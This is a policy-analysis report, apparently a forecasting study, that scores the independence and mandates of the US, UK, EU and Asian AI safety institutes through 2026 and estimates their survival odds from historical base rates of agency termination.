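In late September, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and dealings with industry (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026). The government also reached a voluntary safety accord with the leading companies that month. Some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, 2026).

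CAISI accordingly became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's current page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still describes the center as industry's primary point of contact for testing and collaborative research, now on "commercial SI systems". The page's opening repeats the June 2025 mission almost word for word. A forecaster who reacted to the third name would be reacting to a change of vocabulary across the whole executive branch.

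Two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that the center's connection to the White House was recent and informal, and that staff had been asked to report to a White House office. ABC News carried the article on November 8. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

Critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts should do this work instead. Supporters of the arrangement expect it to bring prominence and perhaps money.

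The June episode gives some support to both sides. CAISI had the technical staff and had tested the model, but the people with access to the president made the decision without relying much on the center. Someone who wants the center to matter could reasonably conclude that it needs to take part in such decisions. But the same people had just paused its public reports. So far the critics have more evidence, since the reports were paused and the extra money has not arrived. The optimists could still be right if the center gets a bigger appropriation and a permanent director in 2027, and above all if it publishes a result that an American company would have preferred to keep quiet.

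### Ten million dollars and a bill

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center for fiscal 2026, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News. Transformer puts the British budget at nearly six times the American one because it also counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings the American total to about $15 million. Both ratios imply a British budget of about $80 million to $90 million.

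Britain's institute also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, and the effect shows in the safety documents companies publish for their models. Transformer found that the documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had discovered and none that CAISI had.

Members of both parties want to give the center more support. A letter from House members in April, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), argued that investing in NIST and the center would support the administration's own AI plans. OpenAI has also asked for more money and support for the center. On June 25 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the center into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorize $20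 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032 and rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment.

The figure is low because House rules keep a bill from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million for the center. An authorization only permits spending, and Congress would still have to approve the money each year.

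The bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would also commission a study on moving the center out of NIST. Some members have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or War departments, arguing that Commerce exists to promote economic growth and may treat safety as an obstacle. A larger draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would move the center out of NIST but keep it inside Commerce, and have it license private auditors of AI companies. That draft lost most of its Democratic support because it would also override many state AI laws.

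As of July, the full House had not voted on the committee's bill. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse. Supporters would then have to introduce it again, but the committee's unanimous vote is a decent sign for a second attempt.

### Scoring the center

Here are the scores for the end of each year, with 2026 provisional because the year has a few weeks to run.

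| Indicator | Late 2024 | Late 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Appointments | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Money | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Access to models | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Freedom to publish | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| **Independence score** | **2** | **2** | **1 or 2** |
| **Mandate code** | Kept | Widened | Widened |

The *Legal basis* score is 0 throughout. Lutnick renamed the institute and rewrote its task list in a single press release, without asking Congress, and a successor could close it the same way. NIST's statute protects the laboratory but not this office inside it. Because the score is 0, doubling this indicator or leaving it out as a robustness check changes nothing.

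*Appointments* is 0 because no law gives the director a fixed term or limits the grounds for dismissal. Accounts differ on whether the White House or the Commerce Department removed Burns, but the score is the same either way, because someone outside the center removed its head within days. Fall's resignation would not by itself lower the score if the post was temporary, as claimed.

*Money* is 0 because Congress sets the amount each year. The two-year technology loan is a partial exception in 2026, but it supplies only about a third of that year's funds.

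*Access* scored 1 by late 2024 because of the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements were still in place in 2025, and the center renegotiated them before adding three companies in May 2026. The score never reaches 2 because developers can still withdraw. The 2026 score is the most likely to need correcting. Transformer's sources said in July that testing continued as before, but the June order created a second, classified route for early models. If companies start to use only that route, the score falls to 0 even if no agreement is canceled.

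*Freedom to publish* is 1 in 2024 because the institute published results on a named model but had no written right to publish over its department's objections. It is 1 in 2025 for the same reason, based on the Kimi K2 Thinking report. In 2026 the center again published results on named models, but the score would be 0 if an official outside the center now approves every report. No public document establishes whether this is the case, so the 2026 entry is a range.

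The mandate code depends on a body's main task, which for this center is testing advanced models for dangerous capabilities. The center still does this in 2026, so "replaced" does not apply. "Widened" fits 2025 because the center kept its testing and guidance work and added work on foreign models and on behalf of industry. A stricter coder could object that risks to individual rights are no longer on the list. If those counted as a separate task, the center would have lost one task and gained several, and the coding rules have no label for that. I would not want a forecast to depend on this point, so I would record the loss beside the code.

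The center's independence has not drifted under the rule set out earlier, which requires a lasting change of at least two points, but that result is misleading as a description of 2026. Because the center scores 2, it can lose two points only by losing both its access to unreleased models and its freedom to publish. A fall from 8 to 6 would have been much easier to see. For bodies that start this low, the log of episodes is more informative than the total score. The center's log should include Burns's removal, the deleted agreements page, the publication pause and the informal reporting line.

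The scale is also slow to show improvement. If Obernolte's bill became law in its committee form, legal basis would rise to 1, since a statute would create the center but the commerce secretary could still direct its work. Money would stay at 0, because Congress would still decide the amount each year. The total would be 2 or 3, and the change would again fall short of the two-point threshold. To reach 4, the center would probably also need Congress to protect its director from dismissal or give it a legal right to see models before release, but the committee's bill is mainly designed to make the center's existing work permanent.

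## The British AI Security Institute and other public bodies, 2023 to 2026

The British institute has no stronger legal basis than the American center, and a minister could close it about as easily. Yet it has had more money, a larger staff and, by the end of 2026, the close attention of the prime minister. In autumn 2026, the American government alarmed the institute by interrupting its supply of unreleased models.

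### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government set aside £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June. At the time, the department responsible employed one full-time researcher on the most advanced AI. In November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute.

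The founding documents gave the institute three tasks: to test advanced models, do research on AI safety, and share what it learned with governments, companies and the public. Ministers said from the start that it would not be a regulator. It was to study risks ranging from bias and misinformation to people losing control of AI altogether.

The AI Security Institute hired quickly. Its *Fourth progress report*, from the run-up to the Seoul summit of May 2024, counts more than 30 technical researchers. By then the institute had also announced an office in San Francisco and a partnership with its Canadian counterpart, and it had released Inspect, a free toolkit for running evaluations. Several other national institutes now use Inspect, including the American one, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. This gives the British institute some influence over how others test models, even when companies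 show it nothing new.

The institute's first published results came from tests in April 2024 on models already public. The tests covered hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and models' ability to act on their own. The institute identified the models only by color, so readers could not tell which company's model had which weakness. Later that year it published evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 by name, both jointly with the American institute.

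### "Safety" becomes "Security"

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the institute on February 14, 2025, at the Munich Security Conference. Three days earlier, at a summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance had attacked what he saw as excessive worry about AI safety, and many people took the new name as a gesture toward Washington.

Kyle said that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team, run with the Home Office, would study criminal misuse.

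The institute dropped discrimination by AI systems as a subject and added another, but its main task was still testing advanced models for dangerous capabilities. The coding rules count a swap of minor tasks as "kept". Someone mainly concerned about discrimination would reasonably object, and the coder should note the loss beside the code.

The institute's later work suggests that the new name changed less than it seemed to. The AI Security Institute's publications from May and June 2026 include a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee, which is a classic safety question. They also include a five-language benchmark of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked, which has little to do with national security in the narrow sense.

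### The 2026 Budget

City AM's headline figure for the October 2026 Budget, more than £700 million, covers British technology firms as well as AI safety (Koopman, *Budget 2026*, 2026). The government's figure for security is £500 million, for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defenses, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. That is in addition to £200 million from the last Spending Review, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

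The institute's share of the £500 million is £120 million. It will pay for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). This is a large sum even for a body whose annual budget was already several times that of the American center, but the yearly increase depends on how long the money has to last. Over four years, for example, it would be £30 million.

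The same package created an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. OpenAI and Anthropic are to support the lab with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab is separate from the institute, but ministers could copy the arrangement if they want to expand public testing cheaply.

### Working on goodwill

When a developer gives the institute access to a model before release, the testers report what they find, and the company decides what to fix and when to release. Companies get expert testing and some public credit, and the institute sees models early. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way.

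The institute has no power to compel companies to cooperate. Labour ministers talked of changing that. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants the institute to become an independent regulator, says that Kyle planned to make the companies' commitments mandatory and that the government promised to put the institute on a statutory footing. As of August 2026 the government had not announced mandatory testing, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament on July 8 that legislation might eventually play a part. He also pointed out that the institute already received recent frontier models before release.

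That reassurance lasted eleven weeks.

### Seventeen days

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, explains that under the voluntary review in President Trump's June order, the US government would see a model before any other "trusted partner" did. RUSI saw the order as moving decisions about access out of open politics.

On September 24 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had also been involved in pausing the American center's public reports. A senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners saw the models, and that this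 had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Trump and Andy Burnham, Britain's new prime minister, had met at the United Nations two days before the report.

Anthropic seems to have complied. It withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute and announced that only a set of American organizations could use it. It said it was working with the US government to widen access to partners in the US and abroad. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that the institute had no access to the model. OpenAI would not comment.

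The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had reversed itself and developers could again give Britain early access to their models. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately answered questions about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan said the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government" (Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)).

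The often-quoted figure of 17 days is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. The interruption may have been longer, since Anthropic had already held back its model when the first story appeared.

Neither government has explained why the reversal happened. If Washington dropped the rule that it must see each model first, the institute is roughly back where it was. If American testers had only finished with that batch of models, the same thing could happen at the next major release. The official's remark about "every new frontier model" makes the second explanation plausible, and a forecaster should put a fair amount of weight on a repeat.

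In September the institute depended on a foreign government's permission as well as the company goodwill that people usually mention, and Anthropic's own opinion of the institute may not have affected the outcome. The reported request did not include Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London, so the institute probably kept some access throughout.

### The Commons committee

The House of Commons committee that oversees business and science heard its first evidence on October 13, two days after the Telegraph story. Former OpenAI and Anthropic employees first explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then had to respond, and the institute appeared last, alongside senior officials (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*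 (2026)).

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) followed on November 18. The members praised the institute's work and wanted its access and talent protected. But they listed ten gaps in Britain's framework, and the second is the lack of any statutory power to see models. Voluntary cooperation, they wrote, cannot guarantee access before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

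Under present arrangements, even perfect access would not let the institute stop a company from releasing a model that the institute considered too dangerous. The committee therefore also listed the lack of power to restrict or halt a release as a gap. It wanted the government, answerable to Parliament, to make such decisions, informed by the institute's research. The institute would then remain a testing body, which is probably good for its mandate, since a body that both tests and bans models comes under much heavier pressure over each result.

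The events of September showed the limits of an access law. The committee noted that firms based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the strongest models. Parliament could make early access a condition of selling in Britain, but Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organizations. The law would have given Britain leverage only once Anthropic wanted British customers, and by then American officials would already have had access.

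A legal duty to Britain would still have some value, because it would give a company a better answer to an informal request from the US government than voluntary cooperation does.

### Toward the center of government

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and soon merged the institute's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with the business department (Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026)). Seven weeks later, ministers admitted that parts of the old department had still not been assigned to a new one (Koopman (2026), *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*). On November 30, the institute's web page carrying its letter to the prime minister still described it as part of the abolished department (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham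 from AI Security Institute*).

The letter shows where the institute's real connections had moved. De Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the director of research, signed it on November 29. They warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes the letter as saying that the prospect of AI systems improving themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". The directors stressed that they were uncertain, but thought capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. They saw no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be good enough for much stronger systems.

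*Burnham* (Self, 2026) quotes the directors as writing that clear signs of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". In effect, the directors of a testing body were telling their government that testing might not give enough warning.

Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter and quoted it the next day to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons committees. He announced a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He set out four principles for it: people must be able to tell when AI goes wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks, independent experts must be able to check on them, and AI must stay out of the hands of bad actors.

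The institute gained the job of publishing details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and its independent evaluations to the companies.

The institute's links to the prime minister are older than this government. De Zoete advised Sunak on AI in 2023. Jade Leung was for a time both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* quotes her under both titles. At the end of September 2026 she stepped back from both full-time jobs for personal reasons. She became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, the prime minister's team for preparing the country for AI, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution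 (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). Her new posts still link the institute to the prime minister, though more loosely than before.

### Scoring the institute

| Indicator | Late 2023 | Early 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Appointments | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Money | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Access to models | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |
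| Freedom to publish | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Independence score** | **0 or 1** | **2** | **3** |
| **Mandate code** | Kept | Kept | Widened |

The institute scores 0 on *Legal basis* and *Appointments* throughout, because ministers created it without a statute and no law protects its director. The promised legislation would change the *Legal basis* score and perhaps the *Appointments* score.

The *Money* score rises to 1 because the government now plans the institute's funding through a Spending Review, which sets budgets for several years. In 2023 ministers had said that funding would continue for the rest of the decade, but only if the institute kept showing that it needed the money, which is close to an annual decision. A coder could still refuse the point, because the government added £120 million in the middle of a Spending Review period and could also cut funding mid-period.

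On *Access*, companies had promised at Bletchley to let governments test their models, but at the end of 2023 the institute was only weeks old and had published nothing about an unreleased model. The score has been 1 since then. The interruption in September does not change the score, because access had resumed before the December count, but the log should include it with its dates.

*Freedom to publish* starts at 0 because the institute had not published any results on named models. The score rises to 1 at the end of 2024, and the joint report on Kimi K3 keeps it at 1 in 2026. It cannot reach 2 because the institute has no written right to publish against ministers' wishes.

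Under the drift rule, a rise from 0 or 1 to 3 counts as a lasting gain in independence if it survives the next count. That would overstate the institute's gain, because nearly any new body's score rises from the bottom of the scale once it begins to work. The first full year of operation is a more sensible baseline, and measured from there the gain is one point.

The mandate counts as "widened" in late 2026 because the institute is working on standards for the G20. Drafting rules for governments to negotiate over takes different skills from testing models, and the same senior people will have to do both. A lenient coder could call the standards work an extension of the institute's founding duty to share knowledge, but the case for "widened" is stronger. The institute is also working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how the government should respond to incidents involving AI agents.

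### Influence and distance

The British institute's score of 3 is only slightly higher than the American center's 1 or 2 because the scale measures protection, and the British advantage is mostly influence. In June the American center had only a marginal role in a decision about a model it had tested itself. In November the British institute's directors wrote to the prime minister on a Sunday, and he quoted them in Parliament the next day.

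Influence has helped the institute so far. The prime minister's interest probably helped to secure the new money, and the October announcement suggests that ministers had raised access with Washington. An arm's-length institute with its own statute but no senior contacts might have waited much longer than 17 days.

The possible loss of freedom to publish is harder to see because nobody has yet tested that freedom. Burnham wanted the letter published, and it gave scientific backing to a speech he was about to make and an agreement he hopes to host. The letter is carefully hedged and may be right, but it is poor evidence of freedom to publish. Better evidence would be a published warning that the prime minister would have preferred to keep private, such as a finding that a system in use across the health service is easy to manipulate, or a view that the Manchester Compact is too weak to matter.

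The institute's future may also depend on who is prime minister, and Britain has had three since it opened. Sunak built it around a safety summit, Keir Starmer's government renamed it and talked more about growth, and Burnham has put it at the front of his foreign policy. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, noted how far Burnham had rearranged technology policy within days of taking office. A successor could rearrange it again just as fast, and might see the institute as Burnham's project. The institute's closeness to the prime minister probably makes its future more variable in both directions, so a forecast for it should have a wider spread than one for a lower-profile agency with a similar score.

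Ties to companies also raise questions about independence. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford had taken a global lobbying job at Anthropic and planned to keep chairing ARIA, the government agency that funds ambitious research. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). The institute is separate from ARIA, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the two to choose research priorities together.

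### The EU AI Office

The European Union, by contrast, started with the law. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, lets the European Commission demand documents from companies that make general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine these companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

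These powers belong to the Commission, and the AI Office is part of the Commission's digital policy department. The Commission can reassign the official who heads the Office. The Office's superiors also negotiate with Washington over trade and want a European AI industry to flourish, and promoting AI has been one of the Office's own tasks since it opened. The main counterweight is a panel of independent scientists, who can send the Office a formal alert about a model.

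The Office scores 1 on the scale for legal basis and 0 for appointments. Access is harder to score. The Office can compel a company to open up a model, but its powers mainly concern models already on the European market, and the scale gives points for seeing a model before release. Britain usually gets that early access because companies agree to provide it. A forecaster should record the Office's legal power separately, since it will matter a great deal if voluntary access ends.

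In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, which were due in August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators agreed to new dates of December 2027 for most such systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The dates for the duties on general-purpose models did not change. The Commission also proposed giving the Office more supervision of products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office kept its core job while lawmakers delayed the rules around it and sought to add to its work, which is roughly the layering that Mahoney and Thelen's scheme predicts for a well-defended body.

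### Japan and South Korea

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. The institute coordinates many ministries' work and publishes guides on how to evaluate AI systems and test them by attacking them. It has no power over companies. Being inside an established agency gives it some protection, as NIST once seemed to give the American institute.

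South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 within a government-funded electronics research center. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister run such an institute. It therefore earns a point for legal basis that Britain's does not, though the minister still directs it. The comparison suggests that a statute is not the main sign of a strong institute, since the British institute's advantages are its access to AI models and to the prime minister.

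### The international network

Governments agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to link their institutes, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November. Its members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, which was the first chair. The network was meant to build a shared scientific understanding of AI risks, and some members soon jointly tested the same model to see whether their methods gave consistent results.

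In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name dropped "safety", as the British and American members had already done with theirs. The network's stated purpose moved toward the science of measurement, on which a US administration hostile to talk of "safety" could still cooperate. "Narrowed" seems the fairest code for this change. The loss may be small, because common testing methods were already the most useful thing the network produced.

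The network's future now depends partly on the G20. Britain coordinates the network, but Burnham has asked the institute to write standards for the G20, which includes China and India, and has offered the institute's help directly to other countries. The institute also signed a separate agreement with its Australian counterpart in May 2026. If the important negotiations move to the G20, the network could become a workshop for technical staff, or it could supply the test methods that a Manchester Compact would need. An early hint should be whether the draft standards due before the Miami meeting build on the network's joint tests.

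## Choosing historical comparisons and base rates

The oldest AI safety institutions opened about three years ago, so a forecaster can't tell from their records how often such a body lasts twenty years and has to look at older institutions. The forecaster chooses a set of past cases, called a *reference class*, and counts how many survived, changed or ended. The share of cases with a given outcome is the *base rate*, which serves as the starting probability for that outcome.

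The choice of comparison leaves a lot of room for wishful thinking. In 1994 congressional Republicans promised to abolish three science agencies in the Interior Department, and *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) describes what followed. The Bureau of Mines closed. The National Biological Service stopped being a separate agency, and most of its staff moved to the Geological Survey. The Geological Survey was also on the list, but it carried on as it had since 1879. A forecaster could cite the Bureau of Mines to support pessimism about the American center for AI testing, or the Geological Survey to support optimism, and either would be a real precedent. Forecasters should therefore write down which cases count before looking up how any of them ended.

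### What to match

It seems worth matching institutions on their legal basis, who funds them, who controls their access to what they examine, and how contested their subject is. Age and country also matter, but they are easy to match and hard to misrepresent.

For the American center, a rule might be to include federal bodies that a department created without a statute, that depend on annual appropriations, that examine companies' products only with the companies' consent, and whose purpose a later administration disputed. The rule doesn't depend on outcomes, so another person could apply it and get much the same list.

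A list of close historical matches for AI safety institutions would be short, so it would give a poor estimate of the base rate. If two of five such bodies had lasted twenty years, the survival rate would be 40 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 5 to 85 percent. It is usually better to take the base rate from a large class of institutions that match on one or two features, then use the close matches to decide whether to adjust that rate up or down.

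### How long government agencies last

Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) gave some support to the belief that agencies never die. It listed 175 agencies that existed in the American executive departments in 1923 and found that 148 of them, or 85 percent, still existed in 1973.

Studies of different lengths can be compared by converting such figures into a *hazard rate*, the chance that a surviving body ends in a given year. If the hazard *h* is constant, the share still alive after *t* years is e^(−ht). Of Kaufman's 175 agencies, 148 survived 50 years, so *h* is −ln(148/175)/50, or about 0.34 percent a year. At that rate, about 94 percent would survive 20 years (e^(−0.067)).

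Lewis studied the 426 American agencies created between 1946 and 1997 that appear in the government's official manual. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended. That is 59 percent, the figure given in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, though Lewis's article gives 62 percent. The agencies existed for a total of 6,550 agency-years, so the hazard is 251/6,550, or 3.8 percent a year. This is more than eleven times Kaufman's rate and implies that only about 46 percent of agencies last 20 years.

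Most of the gap probably comes from how Kaufman chose agencies. If the government founded ten agencies in 1930, closed six by 1950 and kept four until 1973, Lewis's method would record six deaths and Kaufman's would record none, because the six appear on neither the 1923 list nor the 1973 one. Lewis reports Kaufman's result as 27 deaths among 421 agencies, which makes agencies look even more durable, since 246 of the 421 were included only because they were alive in 1973.

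Many of the 175 agencies had also survived their riskiest years before 1923, and all were inside cabinet departments, where Lewis suspects that agencies survive more easily. Kaufman's rate would suit a forecast for NIST, which is more than a century old, but Lewis's is a better guide to the three-year-old center inside it.

In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) studied 398 of Lewis's agencies, leaving out those meant to be temporary, and found that the risk of closure started low, peaked at about five years and then fell. The older view was that an agency is most fragile at birth and grows steadily safer as it gains supporters. Carpenter and Lewis argue that because news of an agency is rare and usually bad, and closing one is costly and hard to undo, politicians wait until they have seen enough to decide.

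The exact year when risk peaks is uncertain. The risk in year two was statistically indistinguishable from that in year five, and in some models the peak came as late as year twelve. Still, the British and American AI bodies both turn five in November 2028, so assuming a constant rate probably understates their risk over the next few years and overstates it in the 2040s.

Some later studies give figures between these two, and one gives a much higher risk. *Does organizational adaptation really matter?* (Boin, Kofman and colleagues, 2016) covers 142 American agencies outside the cabinet departments from 1933 to 2011. Of these, 74 ended, or about 1.5 percent a year. Twenty-two lasted five years or less, roughly twice as many as a constant 1.5 percent rate would predict, though some of the agencies were designed to be temporary.

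*Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2014) covers 723 British arm's-length bodies (public bodies that ministers do not run day to day) between 1985 and 2008. It records 420 endings in 5,713 agency-years, or 7.4 percent a year. The rate is high partly because nearly half of the agency-years belong to advisory committees, which often have no budget of their own. The study also counts mergers and replacements as endings.

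| Study | Bodies | Endings | Hazard per year | Implied 20-year survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 US departmental agencies alive in 1923, checked in 1973 | 27 | 0.34% | 94% |
| Boin and colleagues | 142 US agencies outside the departments, 1933–2011 | 74 | 1.5% | 74% |
| Lewis | 426 US agencies created 1946–1997 | 251 | 3.8% | 46% |
| Greasley and Hanretty | 723 British arm's-length bodies, 1985–2008 | 420 | 7.4% | 23% |

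The last column assumes a constant hazard throughout, which Carpenter and Lewis give good reason to doubt, so the figures are starting points only.

### Politics and money

Lewis found that an American agency's hazard of termination was about 67 percent higher when the president came from a different party than the one in office at the agency's creation. It was also about twice as high when one party held both Congress and the White House. The American center faced both conditions in 2025 and 2026, which together suggest a little over three times the risk in years with neither. It survived with a new name and a new task list. These effects are useful for forecasting the next year or two. For a twenty-year forecast, the 3.8 percent rate already averages over good and bad periods, so adjusting it for these effects would count them twice.

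Greasley and Hanretty expected to find the same effect in Britain, with new governments closing bodies that their opponents had set up, but the effect was close to zero. Right-wing governments closed somewhat more bodies, regardless of who had founded them.

But that study leaves out executive agencies, the units that carry out a department's work under its ministers. *The Politics of Agency Death* (James and colleagues, 2015) examined these agencies between 1989 and 2012 and found that ministers tended to close those that earlier ministers had created, especially when the media were paying attention. Missing performance targets did not raise the risk of closure, and the replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. The AI Security Institute is part of a department and has no legal identity of its own, so it resembles these agencies more than it does an arm's-length body.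 Its good test results may therefore protect it less than its admirers expect.

Studies disagree about how finances affect an agency's risk of being closed. Carpenter and Lewis found that American agencies were less likely to be closed when the deficit was high, perhaps because closing an agency costs money at first. Greasley and Hanretty found that higher debt raised the risk under the average British government. Boin and colleagues found that agencies with budgets in the bottom quarter had about three times the hazard of the rest, while Lewis, who used a cruder measure of size, found no clear effect.

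### What legal insulation adds

Lewis estimated that agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end in a given year as agencies created by the executive alone. Closing a statutory agency requires Congress to act, and statutory agencies have more chance to win allies on congressional committees.

Boin and colleagues ranked agencies' origins on four levels, from an act of Congress through reorganization plans and executive orders down to departmental orders. Each level down raised the hazard by about 57 percent, so a body created by a department would face nearly four times the hazard of one created by an act. That figure assumes that every step down has the same effect. Carpenter and Lewis estimated the effect of each origin separately, and in their results an agency created by departmental order faced only about twice the hazard of a statutory one. The safer estimate is that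 a statute halves the hazard compared with a departmental order.

Statutory agencies account for 49 percent of the agency-years in Carpenter and Lewis's data. If a statute halves the annual risk of termination and the overall risk is 3.8 percent, the risk is about 5.1 percent without a statute and 2.5 percent with one. At those rates, about 35 percent of agencies without a statute would survive 20 years, compared with about 60 percent of agencies with one.

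The difference in lifespan may overstate what a bill would do for the American center. Congress tends to write laws for agencies that already have supporters there, and that support may explain part of their longer lives. A statute also doesn't guarantee survival. Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency by law in 1961, and *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* lists it among the agencies that lost their identity in 1999, when the State Department absorbed their work.

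There is less evidence for the other common protections. In the study by Boin and colleagues, agencies run by a board or commission had about a third less risk than those with a single head, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Neither that study nor Lewis's 2002 article tests fixed terms for agency heads separately, so forecasters have no good estimate of their effect. Fixed terms may well matter more for independence than for survival, since a government that cannot dismiss a director has some reason to abolish the body instead.

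Legal form also mattered in Britain, where public bodies with executive powers and departments without a minister faced about half the hazard of closure that advisory committees did. Regulators likewise faced about half the hazard of bodies set up to represent consumers and other groups. Greasley and Hanretty argue that this is because closing a regulator damages a government's reputation for keeping its promises to investors. The AI Security Institute regulates nobody, so it cannot count on that protection.

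### One center, several answers

The American center's estimated chance of lasting 20 years depends heavily on which of these classes the forecaster puts it in. Kaufman's rate gives 94 percent for an ordinary office in an old department. The estimate is 74 percent for an independent agency, 46 percent for a new federal agency, and 35 percent for a new agency with no statute.

The last class fits best because it matches the center on age and legal basis. Even 35 percent could be generous. Lewis's data leave out offices too small for the government manual, and Boin and colleagues excluded agencies' component offices because they believe these die much more easily and often than the agencies themselves. But Lewis also left out research institutions, which might last longer, and members of both parties have supported the center. About one in three seems a reasonable starting estimate.

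This number means little until the forecaster defines an ending, because two forecasters using different definitions could agree on every fact about the center and still score the same forecast differently. Lewis counts an agency as terminated if it disappears with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all change. The center changed its name and some of its tasks in 2025 but stayed inside NIST, so by that definition it survives. Under the looser definition that Greasley and Hanretty defend, renaming a body can end it by wiping out the reputation it has built, so the AI Safety Institute could have ended after nineteen months. *Organizational Demography* makes a similar point about the Dutch air traffic agency, whose new name in 1998 signaled a turn from domestic to European work.

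### International and nonprofit bodies

The international network of AI institutes needs a different reference class. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 intergovernmental organizations founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 of them, or 39 percent, had ceased to exist by 2015. That figure is a cumulative share, not a yearly rate, and it covers organizations tracked for anywhere from 10 to 200 years.

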